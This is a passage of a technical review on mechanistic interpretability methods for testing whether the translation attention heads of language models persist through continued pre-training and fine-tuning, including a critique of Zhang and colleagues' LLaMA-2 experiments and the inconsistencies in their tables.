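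The difference between 0.72 and 0.48 is therefore more relevant evidence than the 0.72 itself. A study of translation could make the same comparison by checking whether the base model's translation scores match the tuned model's translation scores more closely than its scores on another task, such as naming capitals.

### When a threshold creates a change

A fixed cut-off can make a head seem to disappear even if its effect is unchanged. Suppose replacing a head's output lowers the logit of 云 by 0.22 in both models, but the logit itself is 20 in the base model and 25 in the tuned one. The relative effects are

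$$\frac{0.22}{20} = 1.1\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.22}{25} = 0.88\%$$

Under the 1 percent threshold that Zhang and colleagues used for translation heads, this head counts as crucial before tuning but not afterwards, although only the denominator has changed.

Taking the same number of top heads from each model avoids this problem for the lists, because dividing every score by a similar logit barely changes the order of the heads. To compare strength, researchers can measure the change in the gap between the correct token's logit and that of a competitor, such as "cloud" left in English. This gap stays the same when a constant is added to all logits. They can also use the log-probability of the correct token, as Lasnier and colleagues did, but it has little room to rise when a patch helps a model that already gives 云 a probability of 99 percent.

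### Knocking out the old heads in the new model

Overlap and correlation compare two sets of measurements. Knocking out the translation heads identified in the base model tests more directly whether those heads still matter in the tuned model. If the tuned model can no longer translate without them, it depends on at least some of them.

Researchers should compare the accuracy lost when they remove the base model's top 50 heads from the tuned model with the loss from removing an equal number of random heads from the same layers, and with the loss from removing the tuned model's own top 50. If removing the base model's top heads reduces accuracy by 40 points and removing the tuned model's own reduces it by 45, the base model's heads account for most of what the tuned model relies on. If the drops are 10 and 45 points, the tuned model relies mostly on other heads. For mean ablation, researchers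 should calculate the averages in the tuned model, because averages from the base model could disrupt it simply by differing from its usual activations.

As with any group knockout, the damage could come from only a few of the heads. Removing them one at a time would show which, but this can miss heads whose function other heads take over.

A backup head contributes little in normal operation but takes over when another head is disabled. Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect. Suppose head A supplies the word "cloud" in both the pre-trained and tuned models, and tuning has strengthened a backup, head C. Disabling A then barely changes the tuned model's answer. A looks unimportant in this test, even though it still supplies the word in normal operation.

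One way to detect this is to measure A's effect twice, once with the later heads held at their normal outputs and once with them free to respond. If the logit of 云 falls by 1.0 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, later heads are probably compensating. Path patching holds the other heads fixed, so compensation affects it less than it affects a knockout. But a knockout, unlike path patching, tests whether the model would fail without A. In this example, A still contributes, but the model depends on it less than before.

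### Running the old circuit alone

Faithfulness reverses the knockout. Researchers keep the old circuit, remove everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance is left. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, defined it as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)}$$

where $F(M)$ is the accuracy of the full model and $F(C)$ its accuracy when only the circuit is intact. They studied entity tracking, in which the model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then has to name the contents of one. After finding a circuit of 72 heads in LLaMA-7B, they kept the same heads in three fine-tuned versions and replaced the outputs of all the others with averages. They left the MLP layers running, so the test concerned only attention heads.

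In Vicuna-7B, a version fine-tuned on user conversations, the circuit reached 65 percent accuracy compared with 67 percent for the full model, a faithfulness of 0.97. Ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each token position had almost no accuracy, so not just any 72 heads would have been enough.

High faithfulness shows that the old heads are sufficient, but not that they are necessary in the tuned model. If tuning adds a second route to 云 through new heads, and either route works alone, the old circuit would be perfectly faithful, yet knocking it out would have no effect. A knockout could also break translation when the old heads are necessary but no longer sufficient. Using both tests is more informative than using one, but neither shows whether the heads still have the same roles.

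Faithfulness, or how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, has to be measured separately from overlap. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that two circuits with high overlap are not always equally faithful. For example, a translation circuit can contain 49 of the right 50 components and still fail because the missing one carried information about the target language.

Definitions of faithfulness also differ in ways that affect comparisons. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, used

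$$\left(1 - \frac{|F(M)-F(C)|}{F(M)}\right) \times 100\%$$

If a circuit outperforms the full model by 20 percent, Prakash and colleagues' formula gives 1.2 and this one gives 80 percent.

Both formulas become unreliable when the full model does badly, because they then divide by a small number. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) examined a related formula, which divides the circuit's change in output between two prompts by the full model's change. On one prompt in GPT-2 small, the error was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges but about 80 for a larger one. They attribute such extreme values mainly to prompts on which the full model's output barely changes, rather than to important edges missing from the circuit.

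Tuning often makes a model more confident, so its faithfulness scores may look better or steadier after tuning even if the circuit hasn't changed. Reporting the difference between $F(M)$ and $F(C)$ alongside the ratio would make this visible.

### Comparing connections

The tests so far concern components. To find out whether those components are still connected in the same way after instruction tuning, researchers have to score the connections between them, called edges, and there are too many to patch one by one. Exact scoring takes two model runs per edge per prompt, according to Méloux and colleagues. Scoring 100 prompts would therefore require 78 million runs for a graph of 390,000 edges, the largest in Pandere and colleagues' study of base and tuned models.

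Edge attribution patching approximates all of these effects at once. For each edge, it takes the difference in activation between the translation prompt and the counterfactual and multiplies it by the gradient, the rate at which the model's score changes with that activation. Two forward passes supply the activations for every edge, and one backward pass supplies the gradients.

The approximation fails when the gradient at the starting point is unrepresentative. A head's output might have no effect until it passes a certain level, so that the gradient is zero at first even though the full change matters a great deal. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* therefore introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several steps between the two conditions:

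$$s(e) = (z'_e - z_e)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{z_e} L_k$$

Here $z_e$ is the activation on edge $e$ for the translation prompt, $z'_e$ is the activation for the counterfactual, and $L_k$ is the model's score at step $k$ of $m$. Suppose an activation changes by 1, and the gradients at five steps are 0, 0, 4, 1 and 0. A method that uses only the first gradient gives the edge a score of 0, while EAP-IG, which averages all five, gives it 1. Wang, Hu and colleagues used five steps, kept the top 5 percent of edges, and then compared the circuits before and after fine-tuning.

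EAP-IG assumes that the activation moves by an equal amount at each step. Wu, Tonin and Cevher instead weight each gradient by how far the activation moves. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task, and their circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. So part of the apparent instability comes from the scoring method and could be reduced.

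Edge overlap should normally be lower than head overlap, even if tuning rewires nothing. An edge can appear in both circuits only if both components it connects do. If 90 percent of components persist and the losses are random, only about 81 percent of the edges between components can persist. The Jaccard overlaps would be about 0.82 for components and 0.68 for edges. To detect rewiring, researchers can compare only the edges between components that appear in both circuits, and measure how much those edges vary between runs on one model.

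Wang, Hu and colleagues made a partial check of this kind by altering 10 to 90 percent of the arithmetic problems in a dataset, finding the circuit again and calculating its edge overlap with the original. They also ran the check on a model with random weights, whose circuits were much less stable than those of the pre-trained model. This supports the view that the method finds something training has produced, but it doesn't show how much change between two trained models is too large to be noise.

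### Patching from one model into the other

A head can be on both lists and still have different roles in the two models. Prakash and colleagues tested heads' roles with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as the position of an object in the list of boxes. For each pair, they specified how the answer should change if a component carried that information. In a translation prompt, replacing "cloud" with "flower" would test whether a head supplies the source word, and replacing Chinese with French would test whether it supplies the target language.

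"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" (Prakash et al., 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, the most direct test of whether two models use a component in the same way. Researchers run both models on a prompt, take a component's output from the tuned model and insert it at the same place in the base model. If the base model improves, the rest of its network must be able to use the tuned model's output. Researchers can also locate the step that tuning improved by patching different groups of attention heads.

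Patching between the models would test head A's role more sharply if the two models ran on different prompts. Suppose the tuned model runs on "flower" and the base model on "cloud". If inserting head A's output from the tuned model into the base model raises the logit of 花 ("flower"), then head A carries information about the source word in a form the base model can use. The natural comparison is a patch from the base model's own run on "flower". If both patches raise the logit by the same amount, head A's output is interchangeable between the models on this task.

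Patching activations from one model into another only makes sense if the models share a common ancestor. Models trained separately can represent "flower" with unrelated vectors, so a patch between them would fail even if they worked in the same way. A patch between related models can also fail when the circuit has persisted, because tuning may have changed a component's output and how later layers use it in matching ways. A successful patch is therefore good evidence of persistence, but a failed one is ambiguous. Researchers should also check that the component's outputs aren't simply larger in the tuned model, since a larger vector can have a larger effect without containing better information.

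### Subspace patches and dormant pathways

When researchers patch only part of a component's output, as Zhang and colleagues did in the later version of their translation study, they risk activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For*. It can arise when the patched direction is the sum of two others. The activation along the first differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but the activation along it normally stays constant. Patching along the sum uses the difference along the first direction to activate the second.

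Patching can produce the expected output without changing the value a network normally uses. For example, a small network might copy a number $x$ by computing three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and returning twice the second plus the third. The first value doesn't affect the output and the second is zero for every $x$, so $x$ normally reaches the output only through the third. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the direction that combines the first two values equally changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have found where the network stores $x$, even though the third value hasn't changed.

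Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, on a task of choosing which of two names completes a sentence. Patching the whole MLP in layer 8 did not weaken the model's preference for the right name. Patching one learned direction in that MLP reduced the preference by 47 percent. The reduction fell to 14 percent when they removed the part of the direction that later computation ignores. A direction learned in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same correction. They recommend patching the residual stream instead, and gathering other evidence that the model uses the direction.

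Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) They argue that these effects are facts about how networks represent information, and that the proposed check can reject a correct explanation. In the tiny network, the third value is clearly the right one, but the direction that picks it out includes a part that the output ignores. Patching only the rest of the direction changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would label the right answer an illusion too.

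They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The learned MLP directions changed the model's choice of name on at most 4.2 percent of prompts, although GPT-2 does the task correctly about 92 percent of the time. They see this as a failure to find any relevant structure.

The reply shows that the check isn't reliable on its own, but the difficulty remains for persistence, which concerns what a model does on ordinary prompts. A tuned model inherits most of its base model's weights, and probably many of its dormant pathways. The same subspace patch could therefore work in both models even if only one of them, or neither, uses that pathway to translate. Knocking out the whole component on ordinary prompts is a useful test, because removing a truly dormant pathway should change nothing.

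### Prompt formats and test words

Instruction-tuned models, unlike base models, are usually trained with a chat template, which marks where the user's message and the model's answer begin. If researchers give the base model a plain prompt and the tuned model a chat prompt, they change both the model and the prompt format.

The prompt's format alone can have a large effect on the circuit found. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found circuits for individual prompts in GPT-2 small, using a task about matching verbs to nouns. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompt's wording, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They also found that wording affected the circuit in two other tasks and a second model. Méloux and colleagues reported an overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, which suggests much more stability, but they averaged scores over a whole dataset before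 finding each circuit, which may hide differences between individual prompts.

Giving the pre-trained and instruction-tuned models the same plain prompt removes the difference in format, but that prompt may be unlike those used in instruction tuning. Testing each model with both plain and chat prompts is better. If the tuned model's circuits differ as much between the two formats as the two models' circuits differ on plain prompts, then a difference found by giving each model a different format could be due to the format rather than to training.

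The choice of test words can create a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that the model translated correctly, which is sensible for studying one model. But suppose the base model gets 100 words right and the tuned model gets the same 100 plus 30 harder ones. If each model is tested on the words it translates correctly, the tuned model's scores will include the 30 harder words, which may depend on different heads. Testing both models on only the 100 shared words makes the comparison fair, but excludes the words on which tuning made the most difference. Researchers can analyse those 30 words separately to study how the tuned model learned to translate them.

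### Designing an adequate test

An adequate test would start from one base model and save a copy after each stage of training, so that any change can be assigned to continued pre-training, translation fine-tuning or instruction tuning. It could then proceed as follows:

1. Choose words and whole sentences that every copy translates correctly. Write them in several plain formats and in the chat format, and set half of them aside for the later knockouts.
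2. Use one counterfactual that changes the source text and another that changes the target language. Lasnier and colleagues' separation of language from meaning shows how to do this for sentences.
3. Score every component by its effect on log-probability or on the gap between two logits. Fix the number of components on each list before looking at the tuned models.
4. Repeat the search about 100 times on resampled prompts within each copy, and again with new wordings. Compare the overlap between copies with the overlap within them, with random lists from the same layers, and with the lists for an unrelated task.
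5. On the prompts set aside, knock out the base model's list in each tuned copy. Compare the damage with that from the copy's own list and from random heads in the same layers, and check for backups by holding later heads fixed.
6. Run the base circuit alone in each tuned copy, then compare the edges between components that are in both circuits.
7. Patch the main heads from each copy into the others, using different source words and target languages, to see whether they still carry the same information.

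Steps 1 to 5 are enough to show whether the same components remain causally important. Claims about the whole circuit also require the last two steps, because the components could easily persist while their connections change. In that case, the component lists might overlap as much between copies of the model as between repeated runs on the same copy, and removing the old heads might still break translation, but the edges would differ by more than repeated runs can explain.

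## The direct test: the same model before and after further training

Only one known experiment maps a model's translation heads before and after further training. Zhang and colleagues ran it on LLaMA-2-7B and describe it in a short section of their February 2025 preprint. They report that the important heads shifted a lot after continued pre-training but hardly at all after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on translations. The SFT result is the most direct evidence so far that translation heads can persist through fine-tuning, but the experiment lacks most of the checks an adequate test would need.

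### Two further-trained versions of one model

Zhang and colleagues made two new models from the same base. They continued pre-training one on a billion tokens of OSCAR web text and applied SFT to the other, using validation data from WMT17 to WMT22. Neither model received both kinds of training, although developers of translation systems often apply them in sequence, as they did for Tower+.

The researchers then repeated path patching with the English-to-Chinese word prompts and drew an importance map for each model. They found "significant distributional shifts" from the base model's map after continued pre-training, but minimal changes after SFT. They concluded that pre-training changes a model's core translation capabilities, whereas SFT mostly adjusts its parameters locally and leaves its fundamental abilities unchanged.

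This finding comes from the preprint and may not be in the published paper. Neither the abstract of the NeurIPS version by Zhang and colleagues nor the machine-written summary of that version on the website Paper Notes mentions training stages. Both could easily leave out a short subsection, so this doesn't prove that Zhang and colleagues dropped the experiment. If they kept it, they would probably have had to redo the maps, because the published version uses the newer subspace method of patching. In the summary, the effect of the last MLP layer is up to 50 percent, compared with 70 percent in the preprint, so the new method may have changed some measurements considerably.

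### What the maps can establish

Zhang and colleagues compared the maps by eye. They give no overlap, correlation or count of crucial heads for either new model, and "significant" doesn't refer to a statistical test. "Minimal" could therefore mean anything from no change to other heads in the same layers replacing several important ones. They also provide no map from a second SFT run, or from a different set of words, to serve as a baseline.

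The researchers did not repeat their knockout test on the fine-tuned models, so it is unknown whether those models still depend on the heads that were crucial in the base model. They analyzed what the heads attend to in the base model only, so it is also unknown whether any of the heads changed role.

The test words are another limitation. Zhang and colleagues kept only single words that the model could already translate, so it had little to learn about them from fine-tuning. The WMT data consists of whole sentences, where a model can also get better at ordering words, choosing between senses of a word, or translating without omissions. If SFT led the model to use new heads for any of these, a map made with words like "cloud" and "flower" would probably not include them.

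The map also depends on a single score, the relative change in the correct word's logit, and a second score would have helped. *Ghost Heads Across Training* follows circuits for arithmetic and mathematical problems in OLMo-3-7B, an open model, through pre-training, mid-training and reinforcement learning. It uses two forms of activation patching. One measures whether a patch restores the model's single most likely answer, and the other measures the patch's effect on the whole distribution of possible answers. The paper reports that the two agreed on most components, but that certain heads scored high on the first and almost zero on the second. Those heads would look important on one map and be missing from the other, in the same model at the same point in training. The choice of score, or a general change in the level of the logits, could likewise explain why a few heads appear or vanish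 after continued pre-training.

These results cover one translation direction in LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023. The experiment did not test instruction tuning, since the SFT data consisted entirely of translations. The SFT map supports the fairly narrow conclusion that training the model on WMT translations did not visibly move the heads it uses to translate simple words from English into Chinese.

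### Why continued pre-training may have changed more

The contrast between the two maps is probably real, since the researchers describe one change as large and the other as hardly visible. It is much less clear that the kind of training caused it, because the two runs also used different amounts of data and may have differed in learning rate and languages covered.

The preprint doesn't give the size of the SFT dataset. If it contained 100,000 sentence pairs averaging 100 tokens each, it would have 10 million tokens, or 1 percent of the billion used for continued pre-training. The number of weight updates may have differed much less. Zhang and colleagues report fine-tuning with a batch size of 128 and two passes through the data, so 100,000 pairs would take about 1,600 updates. A billion tokens would take about 3,800 updates in batches of 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The figures for the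 dataset and for the continued pre-training batches are guesses.

The learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights. The researchers used a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for fine-tuning, but the preprint doesn't list one for continued pre-training. If that rate was five times as high, the weights could have moved much further even with a similar number of updates. The heads might then have shifted because the updates were larger, and fine-tuning at the same rate might have shifted them too.

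The preprint also doesn't say which OSCAR languages the model was trained on, or in what proportions. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how much this can matter in the same base model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Researchers continued pre-training it on Basque, once with some English included and once without. Both versions became about equally good at predicting Basque text, but the version with English did significantly better on tasks in Basque. Two runs of continued pre-training on the same new language can therefore produce quite different models, but the study compares accuracy and not attention heads, so it doesn't show that the mix of languages changes which heads handle translation.

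The task in the training data may matter more than any of these. Translation SFT consistently reinforces the existing heads' role in translation, whereas ordinary web text does so only weakly, so training on it can let the heads drift or take on other functions without the loss rising much. If this is the main reason for the contrast, general instruction tuning could affect translation heads more like continued pre-training than like translation SFT, because translation would again be only a small part of the data. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues would then be a misleading guide to chat models.

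Two more training runs would help distinguish between some of these explanations. One could train on OSCAR text, matching the WMT run in amount of text, learning rate and number of updates. The other could train on the WMT pairs as raw text, with the ordinary pre-training objective. If the heads stayed the same in both runs, the name of the training stage would explain little of the result.

The conclusion about "core" and "fundamental" abilities is also doubtful, because a map of important heads doesn't measure ability. The preprint's own scores show that ability can change much more than the map does. In a separate experiment on the same base model, full SFT raised English-to-Chinese translation from 17.0 to 30.3 BLEU, a large improvement. The training data there included FLORES-200 as well as WMT, so this may not be the same fine-tuned model as the one on the map, though the two are closely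 related. Full SFT also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 45.9 to 40.2 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that training leaves fundamental abilities unaltered.

### Other evidence on continued pre-training

Research on other forms of continued pre-training partly supports Zhang and colleagues. *Disentangling Continued Pre-Training* examined models adapted to new languages, across several language families, scripts and model sizes. It found that attention weights changed more than MLP weights, and that replacing the attention components substantially degraded performance. This is consistent with heads shifting after continued pre-training.

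But *Disentangling Continued Pre-Training* also describes a "semantic hub", which preserves the ability to solve tasks while the layers nearer the input and output adjust to the new language. Swapping half of the parameters between a base model and its adapted version reduced performance by only 0.3 percent. On this account, translation heads could change substantially during continued pre-training, because they handle the source and target languages, without the model losing or relearning the ability to translate.

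*Diffract* examines the size and effect of weight changes in individual heads after continued pre-training on mathematics, code, instructions and natural text. It reports that up to 60 percent of the updates to heads can be undone without a measurable loss of quality. Returning the least important heads to their earlier state raised benchmark accuracy by up to 4 percent. The useful effects of continued pre-training can therefore be quite localized, which weakens the idea that localized adjustment is distinctive of SFT. However, *Diffract* does not test translation, and a head whose update is dispensable could still be important both before and after the update.

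The closest parallel for translation is *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025), which applied continued pre-training and then SFT to Qwen3-4B. It concludes that continued pre-training builds representations of Tibetan, and that SFT then adapts the model to the task with minimal disruption to them. This closely resembles the conclusion of Zhang and colleagues. Most of the adaptation was in the embeddings and the output layer, with some in the MLPs of the middle and later layers.

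This is limited evidence about translation circuits, because the location of the weight changes doesn't show which components translation depends on. The model in *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* also improved only from 0.046 to 0.261 BLEU on Chinese-to-Tibetan translation, and from 2.2 to 6.6 in chrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters. If both scores are on the usual scale of 0 to 100, the model could barely translate even after both stages, so there may have been no working Tibetan circuit for SFT to disrupt.

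Few later studies of translation heads have compared the same model before and after tuning. Lasnier and colleagues compared base models of different families and sizes, and Liu and colleagues traced token alignment heads through pre-training. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B in 56 translation directions, but neither model is a further-trained version of the other. Similar heads in both would show that different models can develop similar solutions, but not what happened to any one head during tuning.

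### Training only the important heads

Zhang and colleagues also used their importance scores to decide which parts of a model to train. In targeted SFT, they updated only the heads that path patching had ranked highest in the base model. In random SFT, they updated the same number of parameters in randomly chosen components, and in full SFT, they updated the whole model. They trained with all three methods on translations from WMT17 to WMT22 and from FLORES-200, then tested the resulting models on sentences from WMT23 and WMT24.

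The table gives BLEU scores for LLaMA-2-7B. The last two columns show the gain from random components divided by the gain from targeted heads, one for BLEU and the other for COMET, which uses a neural network to estimate translation quality.

| Direction | Base | Full SFT | Targeted SFT | Random SFT | Random share of targeted gain, BLEU | Random share of targeted gain, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
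| Chinese to English | 15.6 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 16.9 | 23% | 63% |
| German to English | 24.8 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 32.5 | 63% | 70% |
| Russian to English | 20.2 | 25.8 | 27.8 | 23.7 | 46% | 68% |
| English to Chinese | 17.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 26.4 | 69% | 71% |
| English to German | 13.0 | 27.9 | 27.6 | 22.7 | 66% | 85% |
| English to Russian | 12.8 | 19.5 | 20.1 | 15.8 | 41% | 75% |

Targeted SFT did better than random SFT in every translation direction, and the advantage extended to languages that were not used to choose the heads. When heads were chosen for their importance to English-to-Chinese translation, targeted SFT raised English to Czech from 4.4 to 20.8 BLEU, compared with 15.8 for random SFT. English to Japanese rose from 6.1 to 15.3, compared with 11.3. The researchers found the same general pattern in LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B.

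Training fewer heads gives stronger evidence that path patching selected heads where a small amount of training greatly improves translation. Training only the top eight achieved over half of the gain from training 64, raising the Chinese-to-English score to 18.7 BLEU. It also beat random SFT, which trained at least eight times as many parameters. The score reached 20.0 with 16 heads and 20.4 with 32, and stopped improving after 64.

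The choice of heads mattered less for general ability. Full SFT lowered MMLU accuracy from 45.9 to 42.6 percent when the model was learning to translate into English, and to 40.2 percent when it was learning to translate from English. Targeted SFT kept it at 46.0 and 46.2 percent, but random SFT did about as well, at 45.9 and 46.1. Training only a few parameters seems to protect general ability, whichever heads they belong to.

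Full SFT may also have been a weak baseline. When Zhang and colleagues trained 64 heads and all the MLP layers, about 4.6 billion of the model's 6.7 billion parameters, Chinese-to-English translation reached 22.5 BLEU, compared with 20.4 when they trained every parameter. In Mistral-7B, full SFT cut MMLU accuracy from 62.7 percent to 43.0 percent or lower. A lower learning rate might have reduced this damage and narrowed the gap between full and targeted SFT.

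### Inconsistencies between the tables

The preprint's tables are inconsistent about how many heads the main experiment trained. Each head in LLaMA-2-7B has four 4,096-by-128 weight matrices, or about 2.1 million parameters, so 64 heads contain 0.134 billion parameters and 128 heads contain 0.268 billion. The main comparison lists 0.27 billion parameters for targeted SFT and the training speed that another table lists for 128 heads, but its translation scores are exactly those of the 64-head run. A table on adding MLP layers also lists 0.27 billion parameters for 64 heads. The table on the number of heads lists 0.134 billion for both 64 and 96 heads, although 96 heads should have about 0.2 billion.

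Either number exceeds the maximum of 51 crucial heads, so the trained heads probably include some that the researchers' own definition would not count as crucial for a given direction. The "less than 5 percent" in the fine-tuning results refers to parameters, while 64 heads are 6 percent of all heads.

Some translation scores also differ between the main text and the appendix. For targeted SFT, the Chinese to English score differs only slightly, at 21.3 BLEU in the main text and 21.7 in the appendix, but the English to Chinese score drops from 30.7 to 27.6. Full SFT scored 30.3 on English to Chinese, so targeted SFT is slightly better by the main text's score but clearly worse by the appendix's. With the appendix score, random components also provide 89 percent of the targeted gain. The 27.6 could be a copying error, since it is also the German score in the next column, but the COMET and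 BLEURT scores for Chinese differ between the tables as well.

The preprint says that training 64 heads matches training the full model. The later NeurIPS abstract by Zhang and colleagues makes a weaker claim, that training under 5 percent of parameters improves translation and preserves general abilities. The tables support the weaker claim whichever figures are correct.

### Why trainable heads need not be persistent ones

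In targeted SFT, the researchers froze everything except the selected heads, so any improvement had to come from changes to those heads. Its success therefore does not show that full SFT also works through the existing circuit. Full SFT can change the whole model, so it could strengthen the same heads, bring in new ones, or change the MLP layers so that some of the old heads no longer matter. We could not tell which from its BLEU score.

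Targeted SFT works well on heads where changing the weights improves translation, so ordinary fine-tuning may well change those heads too. A head could become more important or take on a different role, and targeted SFT would look equally successful in either case. Zhang and colleagues did not publish an importance map for the model after targeted SFT, so it is unclear how training affected the importance of even the heads they trained.

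The gains from fine-tuning random components are more informative about persistence. Measured by COMET, they were 63 to 85 percent as large as the gains from fine-tuning the selected heads. The weakest result by BLEU, 23 percent for Chinese to English, was 63 percent by COMET. Mistral-7B shows the same discrepancy. Fine-tuning random components slightly lowered its Chinese-to-English BLEU score but achieved 57 percent of the COMET gain from fine-tuning the selected heads.

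One explanation is that the random components started to contribute to translation. If they can do so when they are the only parts trained, some may also do so under full SFT, and the circuit would grow or move. Another explanation is that much of the improvement has little to do with the translation circuit. A base model may translate a sentence adequately but then add more text or continue in the wrong format. Learning to output only the translation would raise its scores, and many parts of the network might be able to learn this. The BLEU gains would then exaggerate how much SFT had changed the model's ability to translate. Importance maps made after random SFT would help decide between these explanations, because new translation heads should appear only if the first is right.

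The preprint's random runs are also an imperfect comparison. If the researchers drew 64 heads from all 1,024, about four would be among the top 64 by chance, and a few important heads can produce much of the gain. Which layers the random heads come from also matters, and the preprint doesn't say that its random components came from the same layers as the targeted heads. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, a test of whether translation heads are reused in other tasks found effects about as large as those of removing random heads from the same layers, and only the consistent direction of the effects pointed to reuse.

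The training method could add to the difference. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the gradients in each layer by $H/h$, where $H$ is the number of heads in the layer and $h$ is the number they were training. If 64 random heads were spread evenly over 32 layers, each layer would have two and the factor would be 16. If the targeted heads were all in the 11 layers where most crucial heads lie, each of those layers would have about six and the factor would be around 5.5. Many optimizers largely cancel out a constant factor, but the preprint doesn't name its optimizer.

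Wu and colleagues used a translation mechanism to choose which data to train on, rather than which parameters to train. They prioritized examples that failed to activate the features they had linked to starting a translation, and report that this made fine-tuning more data-efficient and reduced hallucinated output. As with targeted SFT, the mechanism only had to be a useful guide when training began, so both methods would still work if the features or heads they relied on had changed completely by the end.

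## Translation components across checkpoints and released models

Apart from the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the evidence on translation comes from training runs that nobody designed to test persistence. One study follows a model through pre-training. Others compare base models with the tuned versions their developers released, or look for translation components only in tuned models.

### Token alignment heads during pre-training

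Token alignment heads are attention heads that regularly attend most strongly to the source word the model is translating. Liu and colleagues tracked these heads during pre-training and describe rapid growth, then a stable period, then pruning. The figures below are second-hand, from the Paper Notes summary of their work. The model had 8 billion parameters and a Llama-2 design, and was pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens.

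| Training steps | Token alignment heads as a share of all heads | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8,000 | Rises to about 8% | Translation quality rises from 12.58 to 45.77 in chrF++ |
| 10,000 to 64,000 | Settles at about 5% | Over 80% of the final alignment heads are already on the list |
| 64,000 to 952,000 | Falls to 2.6% | Inactive heads rise to 61.7% of all heads |

If every step used the same amount of text, the growth phase took up less than 1 percent of training and the stable period ended at about 7 percent. The heads appeared while the model was learning to translate, which fits the idea that translation depends on them. But most of a model's abilities improve quickly at the start of pre-training, so the timing alone is weak evidence.

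The 80 percent figure is $|A \cap B| / |B|$, where $A$ is the list of heads at an earlier checkpoint and $B$ is the final list. It measures the share of the final heads that were present earlier, not persistence, which is the share of the earlier heads that lasted. If the model had 1,024 heads, like LLaMA-2-7B, $A$ would contain about 51 heads and $B$ about 27. If 22 heads were on both lists, the reported overlap would be 0.81, but only 43 percent of the earlier heads would have lasted, and the Jaccard overlap would be 0.39.

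The heads that dropped off the list may not have mattered much. With a cut-off of 0.1, a head whose score slips from 0.11 to 0.09 no longer counts, even though it does almost the same thing. The summary suggests that training removed weak, redundant heads. Masking those heads at an early checkpoint would show whether translation had ever depended on them.

Even so, most of the final heads formed within roughly the first trillion tokens and remained 14 trillion tokens later, but Zhang and colleagues saw important heads shift after only one billion tokens of continued pre-training. Both results could be right if heads move mainly when the data changes, since more training on the same mixture keeps reinforcing whatever already works. The methods also differ: one study scores attention and the other measures effects on the prediction. Instruction tuning changes the data too, though it usually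 involves far fewer updates.

### Alignment heads in tuned models

According to the summary, Liu and colleagues found alignment heads in both base and instruction-tuned models, ranging from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. Tuning therefore doesn't eliminate this kind of head, but a tuned model may not use the same heads as its base model. If 30 heads stopped aligning words during tuning and 30 others started, both models would have the same number of alignment heads, perhaps in the same layers. Neither the abstract nor the summary mentions a comparison between a tuned model and its own base.

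Such a comparison would be simple, because the researchers already compared language pairs in the same way. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 20 alignment heads for different language pairs usually had a Jaccard overlap above 0.8, meaning that at least 18 of the 20 were the same. Repeating the calculation for Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version would show whether tuning changes the list more than switching languages does.

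Both models would need to process the same text, since the prompt can affect the score. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. It scores the heads of an instruction-tuned Gemma model with the method of Liu and colleagues, keeps the best eight for each language pair, and uses their attention to decide which words of a draft translation are safe to output. In a diagnostic set of 78 inputs, on average, 17 percent of the attention went to the source text and 81 percent to other parts of the prompt. A chat template could therefore lower a head's score by drawing attention away from the source, even if the head still attends to the right source word more than to the others.

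The heads in *AlignAtt4LLM* are also late in the network, whereas Liu and colleagues found almost none in the last few layers. Tuning might have moved them, but the model family or the prompt could equally explain the difference. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, 2026) provides more general evidence that points towards continuity. It reports that fine-tuning changes attention behaviour little or not at all, although its measures were designed to detect inactive heads, not translation heads.

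### Where the model recognises the task

*Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (Sia, Mueller and Duh, 2024) compared base and tuned models directly, but by layer instead of by attention head. It examined at which layer a model no longer needs to attend to the instruction and examples that tell it to translate.

Their prompts contained example translations between English and French, with or without an instruction, followed by a new sentence. The only labels were "Q:" and "A:", so the model had to work out the task from the context. The researchers then blocked attention to that context from a chosen layer onwards. Within the blocked layers, the attention from position $i$ to position $j$ becomes

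$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + m_j\right)$$

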